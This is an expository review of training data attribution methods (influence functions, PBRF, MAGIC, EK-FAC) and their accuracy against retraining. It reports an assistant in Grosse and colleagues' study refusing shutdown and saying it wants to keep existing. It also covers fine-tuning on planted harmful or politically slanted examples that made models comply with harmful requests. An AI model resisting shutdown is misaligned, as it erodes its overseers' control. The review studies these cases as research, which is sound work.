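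The proximity gap depends on the damping strength $\lambda$, which the user chooses. In the example where training stops at 3, damping changes the PBRF's response to removing the 10 to $-1.75/(0.75+\lambda)$ and the influence estimate to $-1.75/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is 75% of the PBRF value. With $\lambda=9$ it is 97.5%, but the PBRF value itself has shrunk from −2.33 to −0.18. Heavy damping can therefore bring the estimate close to the PBRF value by leaving the removal with almost no effect, so a high correlation with the PBRF means little unless $\lambda$ is also known. Bae and colleagues observed the same trade-off in their networks, where more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors and widened the proximity gap.

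"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" argues that most uses of influence functions don't need exact retraining results, and shows that the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) can identify influential and mislabelled examples. That seems right for debugging, because an engineer will inspect the suspicious examples and lose only a little time on a wrong one. The PBRF is also a convenient target for developers of faster approximations, because it is easier to compute than full retraining and isolates the errors they can fix.

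Agreement with the PBRF isn't enough when the question is about a model that was never trained on the data. This is the case when paying data providers for what they contributed, deciding which data to leave out of the next training run, or claiming that a model would not have made a certain prediction without a certain document. For these uses, a correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF doesn't compensate for a correlation of 0.01 with retraining.

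### How long the predictions last

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion by following the parameters during training. They identify five problematic assumptions and argue that four can be fixed.

Even if the loss is not convex, when its gradient is zero and its Hessian is invertible at a point, the reweighted loss provably has a nearby point where its gradient is also zero, and the influence function correctly gives the direction towards it. If the Hessian isn't invertible, one can hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the same theorem to the rest. However, retraining may not reach that nearby point, because the result depends on the path that training takes, which the influence function ignores.

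TracIn, another training data attribution method, does follow the path. It adds up the products of training and test gradients at several stages of training. Schioppa and colleagues point out that a simple sum leaves out how a change at one step alters all the later ones. They derive the missing term, which removes this error in principle. (The next section covers methods that differentiate through the whole of training.)

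The assumption they cannot repair is that a small change in an example's weight still causes only a proportionally small change in the parameters after a long training run. Let $\theta_{\epsilon,T}$ be the parameters after $T$ steps on the reweighted loss, $\theta_{0,T}$ those after $T$ steps on the original loss, and $\eta_s$ the learning rate at step $s$. They prove that

$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\|\le C\epsilon\sum_{s<T}\eta_s\Big(1+\exp\Big(2A\sum_{s<T}\eta_s\Big)\Big),$$

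where $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. The right-hand side grows exponentially with the total of the learning rates.

The parameters could move apart more slowly than the upper bound allows, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance between them. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT on film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The runs with and without the extra weight used the same data order and the same random choices. The distance between their parameters still grew exponentially, at first quickly and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the natural logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 for each unit of total learning rate. At 30 per unit, an increase of 0.1 in the total learning rate multiplies the distance by about 20.

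They then measured how well influence scores predicted changes in test loss as training continued. They slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. The scores were useful only for a short time, even without randomness in training.

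Schioppa and colleagues therefore recommend testing influence functions on a limited number of additional training steps. This fits Bae and colleagues' analysis, since taking a few steps from the trained parameters has much the same effect as penalising the distance from them. Schioppa and colleagues also used this approach to correct wrong predictions. For each one, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and trained for at most 50 more steps. On BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

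These results are compatible with Han and colleagues' retraining experiment on BERT. That experiment removed 1,000 of 10,000 examples, which has a much larger effect than removing one, and the scores only had to separate the most supportive tenth from the rest.

### Better approximations of the curvature

Since solver error was small in Bae and colleagues' experiments, a better approximation of the Hessian might seem pointless. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on small MLPs trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They compared five versions of the Hessian, each cruder than the one before:

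1. The exact Hessian over the parameters.
2. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the outputs as linear in the parameters.
3. A Gauss-Newton Hessian without the terms that link different layers.
4. EK-FAC, which builds each layer's curvature from two smaller matrices and then corrects its size in each direction.
5. K-FAC, which omits that correction.

To reduce noise in the retraining results, they trained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds each, about 5,000 training runs for every setting. They then measured how well the influence scores predicted the results averaged over seeds. They also measured the error of each Hessian approximation $\hat H$ by applying its inverse to a gradient $v$ and multiplying the result by the exact Hessian $H$. A perfect approximation would return $v$.

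The more accurate approximations consistently predicted retraining better. The exact Hessian did about as well as Gauss-Newton or slightly better, and the other three followed in the order listed. But the size of the error a step added was a poor guide to how much it reduced predictive accuracy. The table shows each step's share of the total increase in error and of the total loss of predictive accuracy, for an eight-layer network.

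| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Lost accuracy, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Lost accuracy, 1,000 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Omit links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Factorise each layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Omit the correction (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Early in training, Gauss-Newton accounted for most of the loss of accuracy in predicting retraining, even though it added little approximation error. The term it omits tends to shrink as the network's outputs get closer to the labels. After 1,000 epochs, omitting the links between layers reduced accuracy the most. The negative entry means that factorising the layers slightly improved the predictions of retraining after 10 epochs.

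These results are compatible with those of Bae and colleagues. When influence estimates are compared with a single retrained network, the warm-start gap can hide the effect of a better Hessian. Averaging over 50 runs and removing half the data at a time makes that effect visible. Hong and colleagues also found that deeper networks scored worse with every approximation, which supports Basu and colleagues on depth. However, Hong and colleagues used no damping and did not test convolutional networks or transformers, so the five versions may rank differently for larger models.

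*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on the Hessian addresses the wrong error. An influence function first estimates the change in the parameters, then uses a gradient to estimate how that change affects the loss on held-out data. If this loss curves sharply, the second estimate can be wrong even if the first is exact. In the example of the mean with a test value of 5, using the exact change in the mean after removing the 10 would still predict a rise in loss of 2, half the actual rise.

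Ye and colleagues' evidence comes from finding mislabelled images in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labelling mistakes made by people. As accuracy on held-out images declined during training, influence scores became worse at finding the mistakes, whether the scores used an inverse Hessian or TracIn's plain gradients. Ye and colleagues infer that the estimate of the parameter change didn't cause the decline. This doesn't follow, since both ways of estimating it could have become worse at the same time. Finding wrong labels also doesn't show whether the scores would predict retraining.

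### Groups of examples

Many practical questions are about groups of training examples, such as all the data from one source. The standard method estimates a group's influence by adding up its members' influence scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing examples that were alike or that all had high influence on the same test example.

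The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The mean of four numbers shows how estimates can be too small and still be ranked correctly. Removing 3 and 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5, but the two influence estimates add up to only 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate for any group of $k$ is exactly $(n-k)/n$ of the true change. The estimates therefore rank groups of the same size correctly, however large the error.

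Koh and colleagues prove a similar result for groups made up of copies of one example, but they construct other cases where it fails. They don't know why it holds so well on real datasets. They also apply influence functions to sentence pairs written by paid workers and find that a worker's influence on the model is unrelated to how many examples that worker wrote.

For networks, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for the way examples act together. Let $g$ be the quantity of interest, such as a test loss, with Hessian $H_g$ over the parameters. Let $u_S$ be the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ over the examples in group $S$. Their estimate of the effect of removing the group is

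$$\frac1n\nabla g(\hat\theta)^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_g\,u_S .$$

The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second contains a product for every pair of examples, which is positive if both would move the model in similar directions. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that two examples with similar features have a positive product if their labels agree and a negative one if they differ. Adding two near-duplicates to the training data therefore helps less than the sum of their scores suggests, while adding two similar examples from different classes helps more, because together they mark the boundary between the classes. On six combinations of data and model, including MLPs and a ResNet-9, the estimate with both terms matched the ranking from retraining substantially better than the plain sum.

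Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, address a different weakness of the sum, which can be close to zero either because no example matters or because large effects cancel out. They split each group into two clusters with similar gradients and give each cluster's contribution its own weight. They choose the weights to account for the curvature that is lost when examples are removed.

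The example of the mean shows that the two corrections fix separate errors. With a test value of 5, removing 3 and 10 raises the loss by 5.63.

| Estimate | Predicted change in the mean | Predicted rise in test loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of influence scores | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| With Heo and colleagues' pairwise term | −1.25 | 2.03 |
| With Choi and colleagues' curvature correction | −2.50 | 2.50 |
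| With both | −2.50 | 5.63 |

Heo and colleagues account for the curvature of the test loss but still underestimate the change in the parameters. Choi and colleagues correct the parameter change but still treat the test loss as linear. Using both corrections gives the exact answer here because all the losses are quadratic, but a network's losses are not.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the plain sum already ranked random groups accurately, and their correction mainly improved the size of the predictions. Rescaling each group's sum by a single factor improved $R^2$, a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions. Weighting the two clusters separately raised it further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression that told dogs from fish with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed. These figures measure agreement with the PBRF,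 whereas Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining. The ResNet-9 result therefore doesn't imply that the method would predict the loss of a network trained from scratch without the group.

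## How training randomness affects influence scores

A training run usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models, whether or not the data includes a particular example. So the question of what the model would predict without that example has no single answer until someone specifies how to handle the randomness.

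Suppose a network's loss on a test image has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, and removing one training image raises the average loss by 0.001. The difference between one run with the image and one run without it would be almost entirely noise. Making the average effect twice its standard error would take about 20,000 runs of each kind. For an effect of 0.01, 200 of each would be enough.

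### How large the noise is

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on two small training sets, one of 150 MNIST digits and one of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a small convolutional network 10 times on each full set and 10 times with each image left out, keeping five checkpoints from each run. They then tested whether each training image's effect on the loss for each test image differed from zero. The table gives average p-values; a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

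| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence functions | Gradient cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

The noise comes from retraining, so a better formula could not remove it. Initialisation caused more of it than batch order did. A larger model was also noisier. For a vision transformer on MNIST, the average p-value for retraining was 0.786 even when only the batch order varied. Pairs with a consistent effect were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence scores only for those pairs.

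Gradient cosine scores a training example by how closely its gradient's direction matches that of the test gradient. These scores were much more consistent across training runs than the effects measured by retraining. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as overconfidence, because if an example's true effect changes from run to run, a score that hardly changes does not reflect that variation.

Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a standard test, uses many random subsets of the training data. Researchers retrain on each subset and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained on random halves of three datasets and split the variance of each output into a part due to the choice of half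 and a part due to the seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. Let $\lambda$ be the seed's part divided by the data's part. If researchers average $R$ runs per subset, even a perfect prediction of the expected output has an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

with the result.

| Model and data | Median $\lambda$ | Highest possible correlation, 1 run | Highest possible correlation, 5 runs |
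| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For a typical CIFAR-10 test image, the seed contributed more than three times as much variance as the choice of 25,000 training images. The two language models started from pretrained weights, which probably explains why their seeds mattered less. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

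### Influence as a hypothesis test

Influence scores vary between runs too. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images from the same class. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method based on random projections of gradients) each selected inconsistent sets of influential examples across several seeds. The paper measured consistency by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

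These scores may be correct for a given run, since an image may affect the model more if it appears early in that run. But they are a poor guide to which images to delete before the next run.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell from the results of training whether an example was in the data. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of wrongly concluding that the example was missing, and $\beta$ the chance of failing to notice that it was. If the test loss follows a bell curve in both cases, with the same width and with means $\mu$ standard deviations apart, then

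$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the opening example, an effect of 0.001 against noise of 0.05 gives $\mu=0.02$. An observer who accepts false alarms 5% of the time would notice the missing image 5.2% of the time. An effect of 0.1 would give $\mu=2$, and the observer would notice 64% of the time.

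An example's average influence across training runs is not always enough to decide whether to delete it. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful training examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the average gain is the same. An engineer who plans to retrain once should probably delete the first, but one who plans to train 20 models and keep the best should delete the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one run will gain the full point.

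The method recovers a single ranking by using a theorem from differential privacy that resembles the central limit theorem. Over many nearly identical training steps, distinguishing the two cases becomes as hard as distinguishing two bell curves, so $\mu$ is sufficient. But an effect that appears in one run out of ten does not fit this pattern, so the theorem leaves the problem case unresolved.

The f-INE algorithm needs only one training run. After each pass through the data, it measures how well the gradient of a batch aligns with the test gradient, once with the example in the batch and once without. It then estimates $\mu$ from the two sets of measurements. Most of the variation it measures is therefore between stages of one run, which may differ from the variation between seeds.

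In one test, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three seeds, relative to their average size. Finding planted examples does not show that $\mu$ matches what repeated retraining would give.

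### Changes in the distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions of some output when training includes the example and when it doesn't. The paper suggests measuring this difference by the change in the mean, the change in the variance or the Wasserstein distance. If each run produces a single number and there are equally many runs with and without the example, one can compute the Wasserstein distance by sorting both sets of outputs, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the differences.

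Suppose four runs on all the data give the outputs in the first row, and four runs without example A or example B give those below.

| Training data | Outputs | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 4, 5, 5, 6 | – | – | – |
| Without A | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without B | 2, 5, 5, 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.41 |

A is more influential by the mean, and B by the other two measures. Measures also disagreed when Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted models to a one-dimensional regression problem. The 30th data point, $x_{30}$, was the most influential by the mean, but its neighbour $x_{31}$ was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Removing $x_{31}$ changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions at the test input vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they identified training examples whose removal would change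 the variance a lot but the mean very little, and confirmed this by retraining.

They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still valid, so a low correlation with it does not show that influence functions fail. This is a fair reply to tests that compare single runs. But if removing one example hardly changes the distribution, a method that always predicted no change would also match the result closely, so a good match for a single example is weak evidence that the method works.

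### Differentiating through training

To predict the new distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models and estimate how each would have turned out without the example. One way to do this is unrolled differentiation, which tracks the example's effect through every training step. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to a small reduction in the example's weight. If every step uses the whole dataset, with learning rate $\eta$ and Hessian $H_t$ over the parameters,

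$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The first term carries the earlier effect forward, and the second adds the example's direct effect on the current step. With smaller batches, the second term appears only at steps that use the example.

We again estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, training from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. The table compares the predicted effect of removing the 10, $r_t/4$, with the actual effect of running the same steps without the 10's share of the loss.

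| Steps | Parameter | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 3.00 | −1.63 | −1.78 |
| 3 | 3.50 | −1.69 | −1.99 |
| After convergence | 4.00 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The predictions apply to the model at whatever point training stops, and they converge to −1.50, which is the influence function's estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the same convergence occurs for stochastic gradient descent on losses that are not convex. The limit is the influence function at whichever minimum the run reaches, plus a possible component along directions in which the loss is flat. The theorem requires the following:

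- The gradient of the example's loss and the Hessian of the training loss are bounded and do not change abruptly.
- The learning rates shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, as with $1/t$.
- The parameters and the response $r_t$ stay bounded, and the parameters approach local minima. At a saddle point, the response can grow without limit.
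- At those minima, the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions, and any curvature that isn't zero stays above some positive number.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges fast enough.

In a test on a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing to the predicted changes. The theorem justifies influence functions without depending on a single minimum. But engineers stop training after finitely many steps, and ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition, so the theorem doesn't establish how accurate the approximation is for a particular network.

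### MAGIC: fixing the seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness instead of describing it. If $f$ is the output after retraining and $\hat f$ the prediction, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The second term comes from the randomness in training, so a better method can reduce only the first. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, which makes the second term zero. The remaining question is how this particular model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data.

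MAGIC answers it by computing the derivative of one output with respect to the weight of every training example:

1. Train the model and compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back through the training steps in reverse, recovering the state of the model and optimiser at each one.
3. At each step, record how the weights of the examples in the batch affected the output, and work out the gradient for the preceding state.
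4. Add up the recorded effects for each example.

MAGIC computes this derivative exactly, while competing methods approximate it. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, MAGIC's predictions for a ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately. Part of its advantage comes from testing on a single fixed run, since the earlier methods predict the average over seeds. Its accuracy declined as more data was removed, up to 20%, because its predictions are linear in the example weights.

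For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU for CIFAR-10. The two earlier methods in the comparison, TRAK and EK-FAC, are 20 to 100 times slower for a single test example. However, MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while theirs barely increases.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights must change the derivative only slightly. Linear predictions won't work if doubling a small weight change doesn't roughly double its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so an engineer may have to alter the recipe and then explain a somewhat different model. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, which leaves out the influence of data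 used before then.

### Lower costs and better-matched optimisers

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that reduce the computation needed to get influence scores for many test examples. Since differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute the scores for any weighted combination of test losses. The algorithms choose a small number of combinations and estimate each test example's scores from the results. MAGE is designed to make the scores accurate overall, which gives more weight to test examples with large influence scores. SPELL is designed to predict the results of retraining equally well for every test example. Each was better at its own goal than the alternatives tested, on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

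*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a large error in other methods that follow the training path. These methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. MAGIC avoids this error because it differentiates the optimiser's actual updates. Deng and colleagues derived a correction for cheaper methods and tested it by removing an example from one training step and rerunning the remaining steps. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and actual effects.

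| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but correlations stayed low at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues trace most of the remaining error to the linear approximation, which worsens with larger steps and with more steps after the removal. Even with a fixed seed, graphics processors can round numbers differently from run to run, though this caused only a small part of the error.

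### Where exact differentiation breaks down

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45%, a value that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 20,000 steps, and this run had 30,518. As a result, 44.7% of the influence scores were infinite or undefined.

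Capping the gradient during the backward pass made every score finite but not useful. The scores' LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance. Stronger damping in the optimiser didn't help because it stopped the model from learning the arithmetic. These poor results are consistent with the exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured between slightly different training runs.

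MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues computed influence over four windows of 100 steps and retrained from the start of each window without a random 1% of that window's data. The median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In one setting with the smaller model, lengthening the window to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08.

Even accurate influence scores applied only to the training run they were computed for. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, scores for the same blocks of text had a rank correlation of −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns across types of data were much more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. With all the worked examples deleted, the model solved none of the 200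 test problems, compared with 148 when random blocks were deleted instead. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, so part of this effect may come from learning the format.

### When the model produces its own data

Fixing the data order assumes that the rest of the data would have been the same without the example. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions determine what it learns from next, so removing one experience can change all the later ones. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes the effect of removing an experience when the recorded later data is kept from the effect when the altered model acts again and collects new data. Rege proves that knowing the first effect is not generally enough to determine the second, and gives an example in which the two have opposite signs. For a model trained partly on its own outputs, a score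 that is exact for the recorded data may therefore have the wrong sign for the actual effect of removing the example.

### Which question each use needs

Fixing the seed is the right choice when an engineer wants to know why a deployed model made a particular mistake, because an average over other runs may miss the cause. But if the engineer then deletes the suspicious examples and retrains with a new seed, whether the mistake happens again depends on the distribution of models that the training procedure produces. That distribution also matters when choosing data in advance. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to guide data collection for robots that learn from demonstrations, and the scores are useful there only to the extent that they carry over to the next policy trained.

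Payments to data owners should also depend on the training procedure. Otherwise an owner's income would depend on the random seed, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that payments for individual documents would be close to random. Payments for large collections may be more stable, though the linear estimates become less accurate when a collection makes up much of the data. The average effect seems the natural basis for payment, but the owner of an example like B in the table of outputs would then receive nothing for it, because its only effect is to make training more consistent.

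Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a method for explaining one model can also describe the training procedure, because averaging its predictions over many seeds gives the expected effect, but that an average can't be turned back into an explanation of one model. Averaging need not take much computation when the scores are used to set payments, because the output can be the total loss on a test set. With 10 seeds, MAGIC would then need about as much computation as 30 to 50 training runs. Explaining 1,000 predictions separately would take 1,000 times as much.

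## Influence functions on language models

MAGIC takes several training runs' worth of computation for each output it explains, which is far too much for a large language model. Influence functions take less, but until 2023 researchers had not applied them to any network larger than a vision transformer with 300 million parameters. That year, Grosse and colleagues computed them for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Later studies used smaller models and tested whether the highest-scoring training examples are the ones that matter.

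### Curvature for billions of parameters

One large cost of influence scores comes from the inverse Hessian over the parameters. Grosse and colleagues reduced it with EK-FAC, which takes advantage of the form that gradients have within a layer. If $a_j$ is one of the layer's inputs and $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to one of its outputs, the gradient for the weight connecting them is $g_i a_j$. The Gauss-Newton curvature linking two weights is the average product of their gradients. K-FAC, the simpler version of the method, splits this average in two:

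$$\mathbb E[g_i a_j\,g_k a_l]\approx\mathbb E[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb E[a_j a_l].$$

The split is exact if the inputs and the derivatives are independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. The two factors on the right have only a million each.

EK-FAC corrects some of the error that K-FAC introduces by averaging $a^2$ and $g^2$ separately. Suppose a single weight has two equally common cases, one with $a=1$ and $g=3$ and the other with $a=3$ and $g=1$. The squared gradient is 9 in both cases, so the curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$, which is 5, by the average of $g^2$, also 5, which gives 25. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct value of 9 here.

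Calculating a gradient for every training sequence that might be influential also takes a lot of compute. Grosse and colleagues handled dozens of queries in one pass over the data, and in some searches they considered only sequences that shared distinctive words with the query. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training corpus. They also left out the attention layers.

EK-FAC predicted the PBRF about as accurately as LiSSA did, but this does not show that the scores predict the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

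### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that it will be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short phrases with this exchange and had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had "grown accustomed to existing" without a bishop nearby. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely and is sorry that the crew must leave. The second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

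The larger model's examples are a more plausible explanation, but nobody tested this by retraining the model without them. The refusal also came from a fine-tuned assistant, while Grosse and colleagues computed influence for pretrained models, which had learned only to continue text. Their scores therefore can't show what fine-tuning contributed to the refusal.

A few training sequences had far more influence than the rest, but no small group accounted for most of the total. This suggests that the models were not simply repeating a few memorised passages. The models were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training sequence that contained the query's key phrases in reverse order had almost no influence.

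### Poor results on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) tested influence functions on data where they thought they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones, prompted the model to give a harmful response, and checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. The table gives the results for Llama2-7b. DataInf is an approximation designed for LoRA, and RepSim only compares the network's internal activations for the training text and the test text.

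| Method | 50% of data harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients without the Hessian | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

With 8% harmful data, a random choice would pick a harmful example 8% of the time. All three gradient-based methods did worse than that, so they must have systematically favoured some of the benign examples. There is good reason to expect harmful examples to be the most influential in this task, because fine-tuning on benign examples alone left the model almost as safe as before, while fine-tuning on the mixture made it comply with about 90% of harmful requests. In another task, Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples for a sentence expressing one emotion would be sentences expressing the same emotion. That assumption is less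 well founded, but models fine-tuned on RepSim's selections outperformed those fine-tuned on the influence functions' selections.

Li and colleagues blame three things, the first of which is error in approximating the inverse Hessian. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, meaning that the loss is flat in most directions, so with damping $\lambda$ the inverse is close to $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix and has no effect on the ranking. But low rank is not enough, because damping hardly affects the directions that curve strongly. Every curvature must also be small compared with the damping. This may have been true in their experiments, where LiSSA and the method without a Hessian gave nearly the same results.

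Another cause is uncertainty about when fine-tuning has converged, since the accuracy of influence functions fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2-7b moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the examples were harmful or benign, but the model's compliance with harmful requests rose by 91 percentage points with the harmful examples and by 0.24 with the benign ones.

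However, an influence function multiplies the parameter change caused by each example by the gradient of the test loss, so a change of a given size may have a large effect in one direction and none in another. The scores can therefore be accurate even if the examples move the parameters equally far. A more serious concern is that the loss on one harmful response may be a poor proxy for how often the model complies with harmful requests in general.

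### Removing a property and looking for it

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a test that checks by retraining where a model learned something. It has three steps:

1. Remove every training sentence that has a certain property, such as a grammatical construction.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains, and keep the test questions that only the first model gets right.
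3. Compute influence scores for those questions on the first model, and see whether the removed sentences rank highest.

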